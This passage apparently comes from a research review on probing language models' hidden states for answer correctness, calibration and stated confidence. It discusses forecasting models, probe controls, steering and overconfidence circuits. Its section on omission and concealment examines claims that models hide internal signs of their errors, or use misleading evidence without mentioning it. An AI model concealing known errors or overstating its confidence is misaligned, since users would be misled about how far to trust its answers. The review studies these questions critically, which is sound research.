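Rescaling the stated confidence would make the calibration comparison fairer, although Xi and colleagues argue that such corrections transfer poorly to new data. But the probe was also better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On EntityQuestions, which asks about people, places and other entities, its AUROC for Qwen was 0.913, against 0.812 for stated confidence. Some answers had no usable stated confidence (28% of Qwen's on one set of questions), so the two scores don't always cover the same answers.

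One example from Yuan and colleagues shows why "sounding sure" needs a careful definition. Asked which British city was the first European City of Culture, Qwen wrongly chose York over Glasgow. It hedged by writing that it was not 100% sure, but then gave its confidence as 85%. The probe's estimate fell between the two, with a 66.5% chance that York was correct. The stated confidence was higher than the probe's estimate, but the probe also favoured the wrong answer. By Yuan and colleagues' rule, this trace would not count as unfaithful, because its error probability is only 33.5%.

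### Forecasts that hardly change with reasoning

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues study predictions of real events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that its developer trained further with reinforcement learning to make forecasts. A typical prompt contains a question and up to five news articles. The model reasons, gives a short answer and states the probability that it is correct.

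The researchers trained probes to predict whether an answer would be correct. The probe they chose reads layer 21 late in the reasoning and uses how pairs of features vary together across tokens. They tested it on 302 questions with ten answers each. They then trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and tested them on 2,960 answers per model.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
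|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The forecaster's stated probabilities were close to correct below 0.5 but too high above it. Forecasts it rated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those it rated at 0.75 only 44%. But the stated probabilities ranked answers as well as the probe did, so the title's claim that the model knows something it doesn't say is too strong here. A simple rescaling might fix most of the problem. Sarfati and colleagues don't report how rescaled probabilities compare with the probe for forecasts. In their mathematics experiment, on a model trained for calibration, rescaled stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe ranked the answers better.

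The researchers also seem to have chosen the forecaster's probe partly by its results on the test questions, after trying every combination of 36 layers, three pooling methods and seven positions. That makes the probe's reported results somewhat too favorable. They chose the GLM probes using separate data, so those results are more trustworthy.

The GLM models are also better evidence that stated confidence leaves out some information, because for them the probe ranks answers better than stated confidence does as well. Part of that advantage could arise because the model had already drafted its answer or probability in the text the probe reads. With such traces removed, the probe's advantage in AUROC was still 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, with an interval that includes zero.

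Much of the signal is available before the forecaster starts to reason. Probes on its hidden states at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. These probes can only distinguish between questions, because every attempt at a question has the same prompt. Some of the signal probably comes from the articles in the prompt. The forecaster was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the prompt seems to contain an answer.

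To see how much reasoning changes a forecast, Sarfati and colleagues forced a larger, 32-billion-parameter forecaster to answer with an empty reasoning section. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after full reasoning for 67% of questions on the main test set, and for 64% and 56% on two sets of questions from other sources. The stated confidence also hardly changed, with rank correlations between the two conditions of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.78 across the three sets.

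These are short free-form answers, so the two would rarely agree by chance, unlike answers to the four-option questions that Boppana and colleagues used. Full agreement would not be a realistic standard, because the same model can reach different answers when it reasons twice. Even at the lowest temperature tested, the smaller forecaster gave its most common answer only 66% of the time. Reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main test set. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

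Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. That is fair on average, but the answer still changed on a third or more of the questions, and agreement between the early and final answers doesn't by itself show that the model had already settled on its answer. The researchers can often use the early answers to decide which questions need reasoning at all. The calibration results come from the smaller forecaster and the forced answers from the larger one, so they don't show that a single model both fixed its forecast early and overstated its confidence in it.

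### Omission and concealment

Omission, where hidden states contain information about a likely error that the text leaves out, is easy to confuse with concealment, where the model knows its answer is wrong and does not say so. Concluding that a model conceals an error requires the further premise that the model itself treats the information as a judgement about its answer and withholds that judgement.

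A probe can predict a model's errors even if the model doesn't represent that it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model's hidden states record that a problem involves overlapping sets, and the model gets 40% of such problems right. A probe trained on answers labelled right or wrong will learn to give these problems a 0.4 probability of being answered correctly. The model has represented the topic, but the probe learned the link between that topic and failure from the researchers' labels. The model may never have represented that link, in which case its text isn't concealing an internal sign of error. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out that a probe alone does not show how the unmodified model uses the information.

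There is reasonably good evidence that a model's text can omit signs of error that are detectable in its activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) took multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. Linear probes distinguished the altered conversations from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. Each altered conversation had an unaltered counterpart with the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the result. Yet the four variants without extended reasoning never hedged, and Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode hedged only 1 to 2% of the time.

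But the same probes could not predict whether a planted error would spoil an otherwise correct final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. Part of the reason may be that the models solved only 13 to 31% of even the unaltered problems, so most of the cases without a "spoiled" answer were probably problems the model would have got wrong anyway. Detecting an error in the conversation is also different from detecting that the model's own answer is wrong. Goel and colleagues accordingly claim only that the signal can be decoded, not that it causes what the model writes.

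Sarfati and colleagues looked for omissions in the reasoning text by removing news articles one at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning text changed no more than it would between repeated runs. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107, so they call the probe a lie detector. But each probability was an average of only three runs, so some of the shifts may be random, and a random shift would not be expected to change the text.

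Their other test suggests that the model does not routinely hide the basis for its forecasts. When they added a misleading article to the prompt, the model usually relied on it and cited it. It used the false evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5% of the 489 questions.

A wrong output can also come from a bias in how the model turns information into words. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, so much of the information the probe found was also available in the output scores. The model scored "yes" higher throughout, though by a larger margin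 when "yes" was correct. Requiring a larger margin before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect.

Villuri and colleagues would call this miscalibration, and use "concealment" only when a probe succeeds but the output scores don't. By that standard, the smaller forecaster is miscalibrated, because its stated probabilities rank answers as well as the probe does. Yuan and colleagues' model is a better candidate for concealment, since its probability of "True" had an AUROC of only 0.721. Even there, "concealment" would mean only that the output reflects little of what the probe found. It would not imply that the model knows about the error or intends to hide it.

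Yuan and colleagues describe the signal as an "epiphenomenal" readout, which accompanies the computation without steering it, because changing the hidden states did not reliably improve the answers. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the model conceals what it knows. If the signal does not affect what the model writes, the confident wording is not a decision to hide it. A test for concealment would have to show that the model can use the signal in one setting, for example by lowering its stated confidence, and that it suppresses the signal in another.

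## What a successful probe may be reading instead of confidence

If a probe can predict from hidden states whether an answer is right, it is natural to say that the model has a belief about its answer and that the probe reads it. That conclusion rests on several premises:

1. On new questions, the probe predicts whether the model's answer is correct.
2. It succeeds because of information in the hidden states, and not because of quirks in its training data.
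3. The information concerns this particular answer, and not something that tends to go with correct answers, such as an easy question.
4. The model has worked the information out. It does not just reflect words that are already in the text or about to appear there.
5. The model uses the information, for example in deciding whether to check the answer again.

The probes described so far establish the first premise. Better probing experiments can test the next three, but to test the last, researchers must change the hidden states and see how the model's behaviour changes.

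Suppose a probe reads the counting example just after "That is six" and gives 47 a 90% chance of being correct. Any of several facts would let it predict success, even if the model had not estimated whether its answer was correct. The model may usually get questions about multiples right. The trace has already stated 47 once, and a careful reader could see that the arithmetic works. The next words are "So the answer is", where a less settled trace might continue with another "Wait".

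### Control tasks

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost anything, so a high score may come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help with such labels, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

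- Linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- Probe with one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The probe with a hidden layer is slightly more accurate, but it learns random labels almost as well as real ones. Its accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

Later papers dispute what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that learning fixed random labels is memorization and doesn't resemble language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that learned random labels with 74% accuracy, although other tests suggested it was selective. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Low selectivity is therefore a warning that a result may be spurious, but it doesn't measure how much of the result is.

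This control cannot be applied directly to correctness probes. If researchers labeled each question at random, any probe would score at chance on unseen questions, regardless of what the real probe was reading. The control labels need some regularity that a probe could learn and apply to new questions.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested whether their probes were reading position in the trace. They took hidden states from the written reasoning of two models on 25 tasks, inserted each state into a run where the same model had to answer the same question directly, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Earlier states led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. As a control, they shuffled the labels among states at the same position,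 which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 and the control probes 0.552, so position explains little of the result. The same control would suit probes of intermediate answers, because a late answer has often passed more checks than an early one.

Control tasks don't protect against the leakage that inflated Kirin's earlier results, where related examples were in both the training and test data. Probes trained on shuffled labels can also score above theoretical chance. For a probe that ranks finished answers, Kirin's shuffled controls picked a best answer 33 to 42% of the time when chance was 28%, and Kirin has not found out why. It is safer to compare a probe with its own control than with the theoretical rate.

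### Question difficulty

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a simple example to show how a probe can succeed without reading anything about the answer. In the example, a benchmark mixes easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. The model gets most of the first kind right and most of the second kind wrong, so a probe can predict correctness just by detecting whether a question mentions 2025. The paper proposes comparing the probe with a baseline classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as its year, subject and length. Hidden states are evidence of something inside the model only to the extent that the probe outperforms this classifier. According to the paper, probing studies omit this control more often than any other.

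Kirin's preprint (November 2026 version) applies such a baseline to reasoning. It tests Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model answered synthetic logic questions that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per question and trained a probe on the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. The simplest baseline was token confidence, measured as the average and lowest log-probability of those 48 tokens.

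| Questions | Baseline | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, hidden states | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set (599) | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | – |
| Second set (1,164) | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | – |
| Second set (1,164) | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |

On the second set, a baseline that combines token confidence with six facts about the question, including its length and the number of rule applications the proof needs, does as well as the probe. The probe seems to have found something important when compared with token confidence alone, but adding the hidden states to the stronger baseline raises the AUROC by only 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excludes zero depends on an arbitrary choice of how to break ties when dividing the questions into groups. Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 ways of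 breaking ties, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

The probe may read more than difficulty even though the scores are equal. The combination scored higher than either part alone, and the two could reach the same AUROC by getting different answers right. But given the equal scores, the 0.24 lead on the first set can't be treated as a measure of the model's self-knowledge.

Adding a difficulty feature also works only if the combined probe can use it. Kirin's earlier versions compressed the 24,576 hidden-state features together with a handful of others. In one case, this left the others with about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" probe was effectively a hidden-state probe. Kirin now compresses only the hidden states and adds the other features afterwards.

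*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a probe that predicts which groups of physics questions make a model sensitive to misleading shortcuts. The probe beat a word-count classifier by 0.11 in AUROC. But adding the hidden states to a combination of all the other predictors raised the AUROC only from 0.705 to 0.772, and the interval for that gain just includes zero. With 135 groups of questions, the study can't distinguish a modest contribution by the hidden states from none.

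The best way to hold difficulty constant is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. On the second set, Kirin's probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 such pairs (95% interval 64 to 83%). Token confidence and the question features did so in 52%. So on these logic questions the probe detects something about the particular attempt. Bulut did not find this after four tokens in a different model.

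A successful probe may be detecting haste instead of confidence. In most pairs, the model reached its conclusion sooner in the wrong answer than in the right one. Across all 237 pairs that Kirin could form, the probe correctly ranked 76% of those in which the wrong answer concluded first, but only 52% of the rest. Picking the answer that concluded later would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for the probe. A sign of haste helps predict errors, but it is different from an estimate that the answer is wrong. Kirin found this pattern after seeing the main result, so it needs confirmation.

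The result also hasn't generalized so far. On school mathematics problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, and on a closely related model it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

Answer probes can pick up features of the question too. Kirin trained one to predict which option the model would choose and tested it on 155 wrong answers. The probe predicted the correct option 70% of the time and the model's own choice only 17%. It had learned to predict the correct answer, which matched the model's choice 88% of the time across all answers. When two answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe predicted each answer's own option only 54% of the time, about chance. The Qwen3-8B answer probe described earlier did predict the model's wrong choices, so researchers have to test each new probe on wrong answers.

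### An answer already in the text

Kirin's restriction to answers without a stated conclusion corrects a mistake in earlier versions of the preprint. Those versions used the text of each answer up to the line "FINAL ANSWER" and described the result as a prediction made before the answer. But a model's reasoning often contains the conclusion that its last line repeats. Kirin reports an audit of 1,557 answers, in which 871 (56%) contained the correct conclusion before the "FINAL ANSWER" line. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing a finished argument, without predicting anything.

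To avoid this, Kirin wrote a program that detects stated answers, and chose the cut without looking at which answers were correct. The cut was 48 tokens, the longest opening in which at least 75% of the training answers stated no conclusion. The program still missed one format, a bold "Final Answer" heading, in 15 answers of the first set, but removing those answers hardly changed the result.

For the probes of Zhang and colleagues, which judge answers that the model has just written, a stated answer is not a flaw.

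On the school mathematics problems, Kirin's original method had a worse fault, because the place where the text ended depended on the label. To keep the correct number out of the probe's input, Kirin had cut each solution at the final-answer line or just before the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. If the correct number is 47, a solution that reaches it stops in the middle of a calculation, such as "33 + 20 − 6 =", while one that never reaches it continues to the final-answer line. The probe could therefore recover the label by learning to detect whether a calculation had been cut off.

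The labels were also unreliable, because solutions that ran past the original limit of 224 tokens counted as wrong. When Kirin repeated the procedure on 600 new problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct under that limit. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the program could read were correct. Of the 2,400 answers, 747 were right but labelled wrong, about four fifths of all those labelled wrong. A probe trained on such labels learns mainly to predict which solutions will be long.

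David's 512-token limit may have caused the same problem. Subhnil and colleagues report that their stored labels also marked some correct answers as incorrect, including answers that their grading program could not read. Good calibration does not rule out these errors, because a probe can be perfectly calibrated against wrong labels.

### What any reader could find in the text

A model's hidden state is determined by its weights and the text so far, so someone with both could recompute it exactly. In that sense, the information a probe finds is never hidden. The useful comparison is between the probe and a reader that sees the same text but not the model's internals, and the result depends on how good that reader is.

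Kirin tested three text classifiers on the first set of logic questions, giving each the prompt and the same 48 tokens as the probe. A word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.641, compared with 0.758 for the probe. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses this kind of classifier to argue that a model conceals its errors. But DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.770, so the probe's advantage disappeared. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 0.552. If Kirin had tested only the word-count classifier or only the Qwen model, the conclusion would have been that the hidden states held information missing from the text.

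The probe's match with DeBERTa is also fragile. Some answers state one conclusion and later give a different one. When Kirin relabelled them by their first conclusion, 77 of 1,745 labels changed, and the probe then scored 0.777 while DeBERTa scored only 0.523. With fewer than 50 wrong answers in the test data, a few changed labels can change the result of such a comparison.

The second set labels every answer by its first conclusion from the start, and the text classifiers do better on it. Across questions, DeBERTa scored 0.701 and the probe 0.683. Within questions, DeBERTa ranked 72% of the 73 pairs correctly, the word-count classifier 75% and the probe 74%. Counting words was therefore enough to match the probe on the within-question test, which rules out difficulty as an explanation. This would make sense if the probe detects signs of haste, because a model that hurries towards a conclusion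 probably writes differently from the start.

A text classifier used as a baseline also needs all the text the model has processed when it is probed. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene in a situation, and compares probes for that decision with a word-count classifier trained on the prompt. The probes outperformed the classifier modestly before the model reasoned and substantially afterwards. *Why2Speak* infers that decision information develops during the reasoning. This is plausible, but the later hidden states depend on the written reasoning, which the classifier was not given. A classifier trained on both the prompt and the reasoning might have improved just as much.

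If a probe only ties with a text reader, its success is no reason to say that the model has information that its text leaves out. The model could still have an internal estimate of confidence in its answer that also shows in its wording. The probe can still be useful, since it can take much less compute to run than a second language model.

### The word about to be written

Just before a model writes a word, its hidden state must contain what the remaining layers need to produce that word. An answer probe may therefore be reading the next word when researchers think it is reading a decision. Han and colleagues tested this with a synthetic task in which a chain of rules leads to one of several named candidates. Qwen3.5-4B reasoned in an ordinary reply, with its thinking mode off. They measured how accurately a probe could read the final answer near the point where the conclusion first names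 it. Accuracy was at chance (18%) sixteen tokens before that point, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the name, it was back to 39%. A lasting decision should not fade so quickly, although a probe that reads only one token might lose track of it.

They then looked at moments when the next candidate is not the final answer. They took the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate, or distractor, in traces where it has not yet named the right one. At this token they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the next candidate named (M) and the other to predict the final answer (F). The emission gap compares how far each probe rises above chance:

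Δ = [Acc(M) − E(1/(K − 1))] − [Acc(F) − E(1/K)]

Here K is the number of candidates and E is an average over items. The chance levels differ because M is always a distractor. A probe that had learned only to exclude the right answer would still be guessing among K − 1 candidates. For the 353 suitable items, the result is:

Δ = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

The probe for the next candidate is almost always right, while the probe for the final answer is barely above chance. Han and colleagues report a gap of 0.696 between them, calculated from unrounded figures. Llama-3.1-8B has a gap of 0.575 on the same task. All of these traces ended in the right answer, so the model's mistakes don't explain the final-answer probe's low score.

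A low score could also mean that the probe was too weak to find the final answer. To check this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the hidden states, using the model's own representation of that candidate's name. The probe was 22.1% accurate without the signal, 24.9% with it at a thirtieth of full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 97.5% at full strength. It could therefore detect a fairly faint signal of this kind, but it might still miss one that the model stores in another form.

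In reasoning models the order can reverse, with the final answer easier to decode than the next option mentioned. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark with thinking enabled, and used a probe that pools all the tokens so far. They again used positions where the next option mentioned differs from the final answer. At the main layer, the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 0.230, while the probe for the final answer beat its own by 0.628. The final answer could also be decoded before the trace had mentioned any option by letter. Imminent words can't explain that, so at least one model shows early decoding of the kind Boppana and colleagues reported, even under this test.

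The reason for the reversal in order is unknown because the two experiments differ in model, task, choice of positions, probe and thinking mode. Han and colleagues tried to separate these causes by running two models on both tasks with the same procedure. On the synthetic task, the probe for the next candidate failed to train. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes reduced their training error. For Qwen3-8B, at each layer, one of the three training runs ended with a higher error than it started with. They therefore computed no results for that task, and rightly did not treat the failures as evidence that the information was missing.

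In the half of the comparison that worked, Qwen3.5-4B with thinking enabled also favoured the final answer on MMLU, by 0.356 at one layer. The same model favoured the next candidate on the synthetic task, so a difference between the two models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But Han and colleagues wrote the rules for the MMLU analysis after an earlier training check had failed, and they call it exploratory.

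The type of probe is one plausible cause of the difference. The probe for the synthetic task reads a single token, whose hidden state is used to predict the next word, while the pooling probe can draw on earlier tokens where the answer was clearest. That would fit the finding of Boppana and colleagues that single-token linear probes could hardly predict the final answer. Pooling is also better suited to a target that stays the same throughout a trace, such as the final answer, than to one that keeps changing. For this reason, Han and colleagues warn against treating the size of the difference as a measure of how much information is stored.

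Correctness probes could have a related weakness. Zhang and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of each chunk, and every chunk except the last ends right before the model reconsiders something. If the last answer in a trace is correct more often than the earlier ones, a probe could gain accuracy by detecting whether the model is about to keep checking or finish. Training the same kind of probe to predict whether the next paragraph backtracks would show how much this matters.

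### How far ahead an answer is readable

Whether a probe can read the final answer early also depends on whether the model could have worked it out by then. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, compared tasks that differ in this respect. They trained small adapters to predict the final answer from one token's hidden state, using the model's own output layer. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the study's 12 tasks.

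In one of these tasks, Parity, the model must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Without reasoning, the models do little better than chance. In the specially trained model, the adapter's probability for the right answer was 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the fourth-, third- and second-to-last digits, and 0.97 after the last. The answer became readable only when the count was complete, and by then anyone reading the trace could also have named it, so the jump is weak evidence of a separate internal belief.

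For multiple-choice questions that test common sense or general knowledge, the adapters could predict the answer much better than chance within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this a rough impression of the answer, because on almost all tasks the early prediction was less accurate than the model's own answer without reasoning. But the lower accuracy may partly reflect the adapters' limits, since an adapter recovers only part of what a hidden state contains, and a probe that pooled several tokens might have closed the gap. Still, a first guess formed before any reasoning would explain the early signal on these tasks and its absence on Parity.

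Xu and colleagues also found that input length, like question difficulty, can give a probe a shortcut. Hidden states at the start of a trace predicted how long the reasoning would be on Parity, but reasoning length on this task follows input length, so the result doesn't show that the model plans its steps in advance. The predictions were poor on a task about finding a path between two points, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path.

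### Combining the controls

A convincing study would use problems that the model solves about half the time and sample many attempts at each, so that most problems yield both right and wrong answers. The researchers would allow enough tokens for the attempts to finish and check a sample of the labels by hand. They would choose where in each attempt to read the hidden states without using the labels, and choose the layer using only the training data.

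The main test for a correctness probe would compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. When the attempts already contain intermediate answers, the test would also match them for position in the trace and for how often the answer has already appeared. The probe would have to outperform a fine-tuned language model that reads exactly the same text, including the prompt. Because such models vary so much, beating one weak model would not be enough. For an answer probe, researchers would also train a probe to predict the next option mentioned, and would separately report the answer probe's performance on cases where the model's final answer is wrong. If a probe detected no signal, they would first confirm that it had trained properly and could detect an artificial one.

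Such a study would also have to be larger than the existing ones. On Kirin's 73 pairs, which came from 43 questions, the probe's lead over DeBERTa was 0.021, with a 95% interval from −0.087 to 0.121. Halving that interval would take about four times as many questions with both right and wrong answers, or roughly 170. Kirin's model got about 90% of its readable answers right, which is why 1,164 questions produced so few usable pairs.

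## How stated confidence is produced and whether the hidden signal drives reasoning

A model's stated confidence can differ from a correctness probe's estimate because the two can depend on different parts of the same hidden state. In a toy model with only two numbers per hidden state, the state might be (−1.4, 1.7) after the trace that leaves out the overlap and arrives at 53. A correctness probe that uses only the first number estimates a probability of sigmoid(−1.4), or 0.20, that 53 is correct. If the layers that produce the stated percentage use only the second number, the model writes sigmoid(1.7), or 85%. For the correct answer, 47, the state might be (1.4, 1.7), which raises the probe's estimate to 0.80 but leaves the stated confidence at 85%.

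Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it seldom rewards a model for giving a percentage that matches how often it is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran suggests that current training may reward signals that regulate caution and style without tying those signals to correctness, but he did not test this.

The toy model also shows how researchers can find out what a signal does. They can add a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, which is called steering:

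h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets the strength. The direction is often a difference in means, the average hidden state in one group of cases minus the average in another. Adding (0, −1) lowers the stated confidence in 53 from 85% to 67% and leaves the probe's estimate at 0.20. If steering along a direction changes what the model does, later layers must respond to that direction, which a probe alone cannot show.

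### From the answer to the stated number

A model could estimate its confidence only when asked, or it could form an estimate while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and without any written reasoning. Their prompt contains the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The prompt ends with a colon, after which the model writes a confidence class. The hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the request, which comes later. If the model formed its confidence only on demand, changing that state in a confidence-specific way should not affect the rating.

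Steering at the line break raised or lowered the confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. This is consistent with a signal that forms at the line break and moves to the colon in later layers. Steering one token after the line break had no effect.

To test whether the line break carries only the content of the answer, the researchers copied the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Copying the state from another high-confidence question caused much less change. The researchers also scrambled the model's access to the answer, which pushed its confidence to the lowest class. Restoring only the original state at the line break then brought back part of the original confidence.

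Kumaran and colleagues also blocked attention, the mechanism by which a token's hidden state draws on earlier tokens. With a short prompt, preventing the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the hundred or more tokens in between. Those tokens can also draw directly on the question and answer, so the test does not rule out some evaluation after the request. They therefore call retrieval the dominant route, but not the only one.

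The stored estimate also contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's words. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38.0%. Kumaran and colleagues call the stored estimate a richer evaluation of the answer. However, stated confidence was slightly worse than the answer's average log-probability at separating right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75).

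They repeated some of the tests on one 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, Magistral Small, which writes a trace before its answer. Restoring and swapping hidden states again pointed to the position right after the answer, but overwriting the state there no longer disrupted the rating. They attribute this to further copies of the information in the trace. The tests concern only the final answer, so it is unknown whether a reasoning model also stores an estimate after each intermediate answer.

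### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Even if the model stores a good confidence estimate right after answering, it could report that estimate badly. Miao and Ungar argue that the model contains the information needed for a good report but does not use it. Their evidence comes from three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models.

As described earlier, the probes for accuracy and stated confidence had nearly perpendicular weights. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (before instruction tuning), the accuracy probe's output correlated at r = 0.80 with the share of correct answers in 50 attempts at each question.

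Two unrelated directions should have a cosine similarity near zero. In a space with several thousand dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. Miao and Ungar therefore also tested whether the two signals overlap in a less obvious way. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its explanatory power. When they removed the ten that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96%. This is better evidence of separate signals than the angle between two probes, though the drop to 72% means the separation is incomplete in some layers.

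Miao and Ungar conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong, which goes further than their experiment shows. Their accuracy probe uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. The probe can therefore detect that questions about overlapping sets are hard for this model, but not whether a particular answer, such as 47 or 53, is correct.

Steering along the stated-confidence direction changes the confidence a model reports. On MATH problems, it moved Qwen's average stated confidence from 66.0% down to 29.3% or up to 92.5%, depending on the steering strength. A direction computed from the base model also worked in the instruction-tuned version, even though tuning had made the model much more confident. There, steering moved the average from 88.4% down to 38.6% or up to 98.6%.

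It is less clear what the direction represents. To get a wide range of ratings, Miao and Ungar added notes to the prompt, some telling the model to be very cautious and others telling it to trust its reasoning. They then compared high and low ratings of the same question. This controls for the question's difficulty but not for the notes, although they claim it controls for the notes too. The direction may therefore partly represent compliance with an instruction to sound sure.

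In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the wording of the prompt changed how the directions for confidence and accuracy related to each other in the model's hidden states. When the prompt required both a rating and a solution, the two directions were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. When it required only a rating, the similarity reached +0.26. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but written reasoning cannot have disturbed the ratings, because the combined prompt requires the rating before the solution. The main analyses also use hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when a model gives its rating after a long reasoning trace.

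### Components that push the rating up

Stated confidence is usually too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model responsible. They studied instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. They measured each model's tendency toward high ratings by subtracting the average output score for numbers from 0 to 30 from the average for numbers from 70 to 99.

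Zhao and colleagues then replaced the model's wrong answers in the conversation with the correct ones. In some cases, the model's confidence rating was much lower for the correct answer than for its own wrong answer. They used these cases to estimate how much each connection inside the model contributed to the high rating for the wrong answer.

Most of the effect came from a small part of the network. The Qwen model has 527,743 possible connections of the kind studied, and the Llama model has 693,267. Cutting the 3,000 most important ones removed 74 to 79% of the inclination toward high ratings. The main components were in the middle and later layers. In the Qwen model, they were mostly MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately, while in the Llama model an attention head in layer 14 had the largest effect. Eight of the ten most important Qwen components on one set of questions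 were also in the top ten on the other two sets, so the mechanism does not seem specific to one subject.

Zhao and colleagues also report that these components respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is correct. This resembles the toy model, in which the stated percentage depends on a number that is the same for 47 and 53. But the researchers chose cases where the correct answer lowered confidence, so they may have found the mechanism behind one kind of overconfidence rather than ratings in general.

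Weakening ten of the components also improved calibration on the full data, which supports the claim that they matter beyond those cases. On one set of questions, the Qwen model's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111. The Llama model's lowest ECE (0.018) came with a Brier score of 0.161, while a gentler intervention gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). Strong suppression may therefore make the ratings more uniform as well as lower. Neither model was a reasoning model.

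### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

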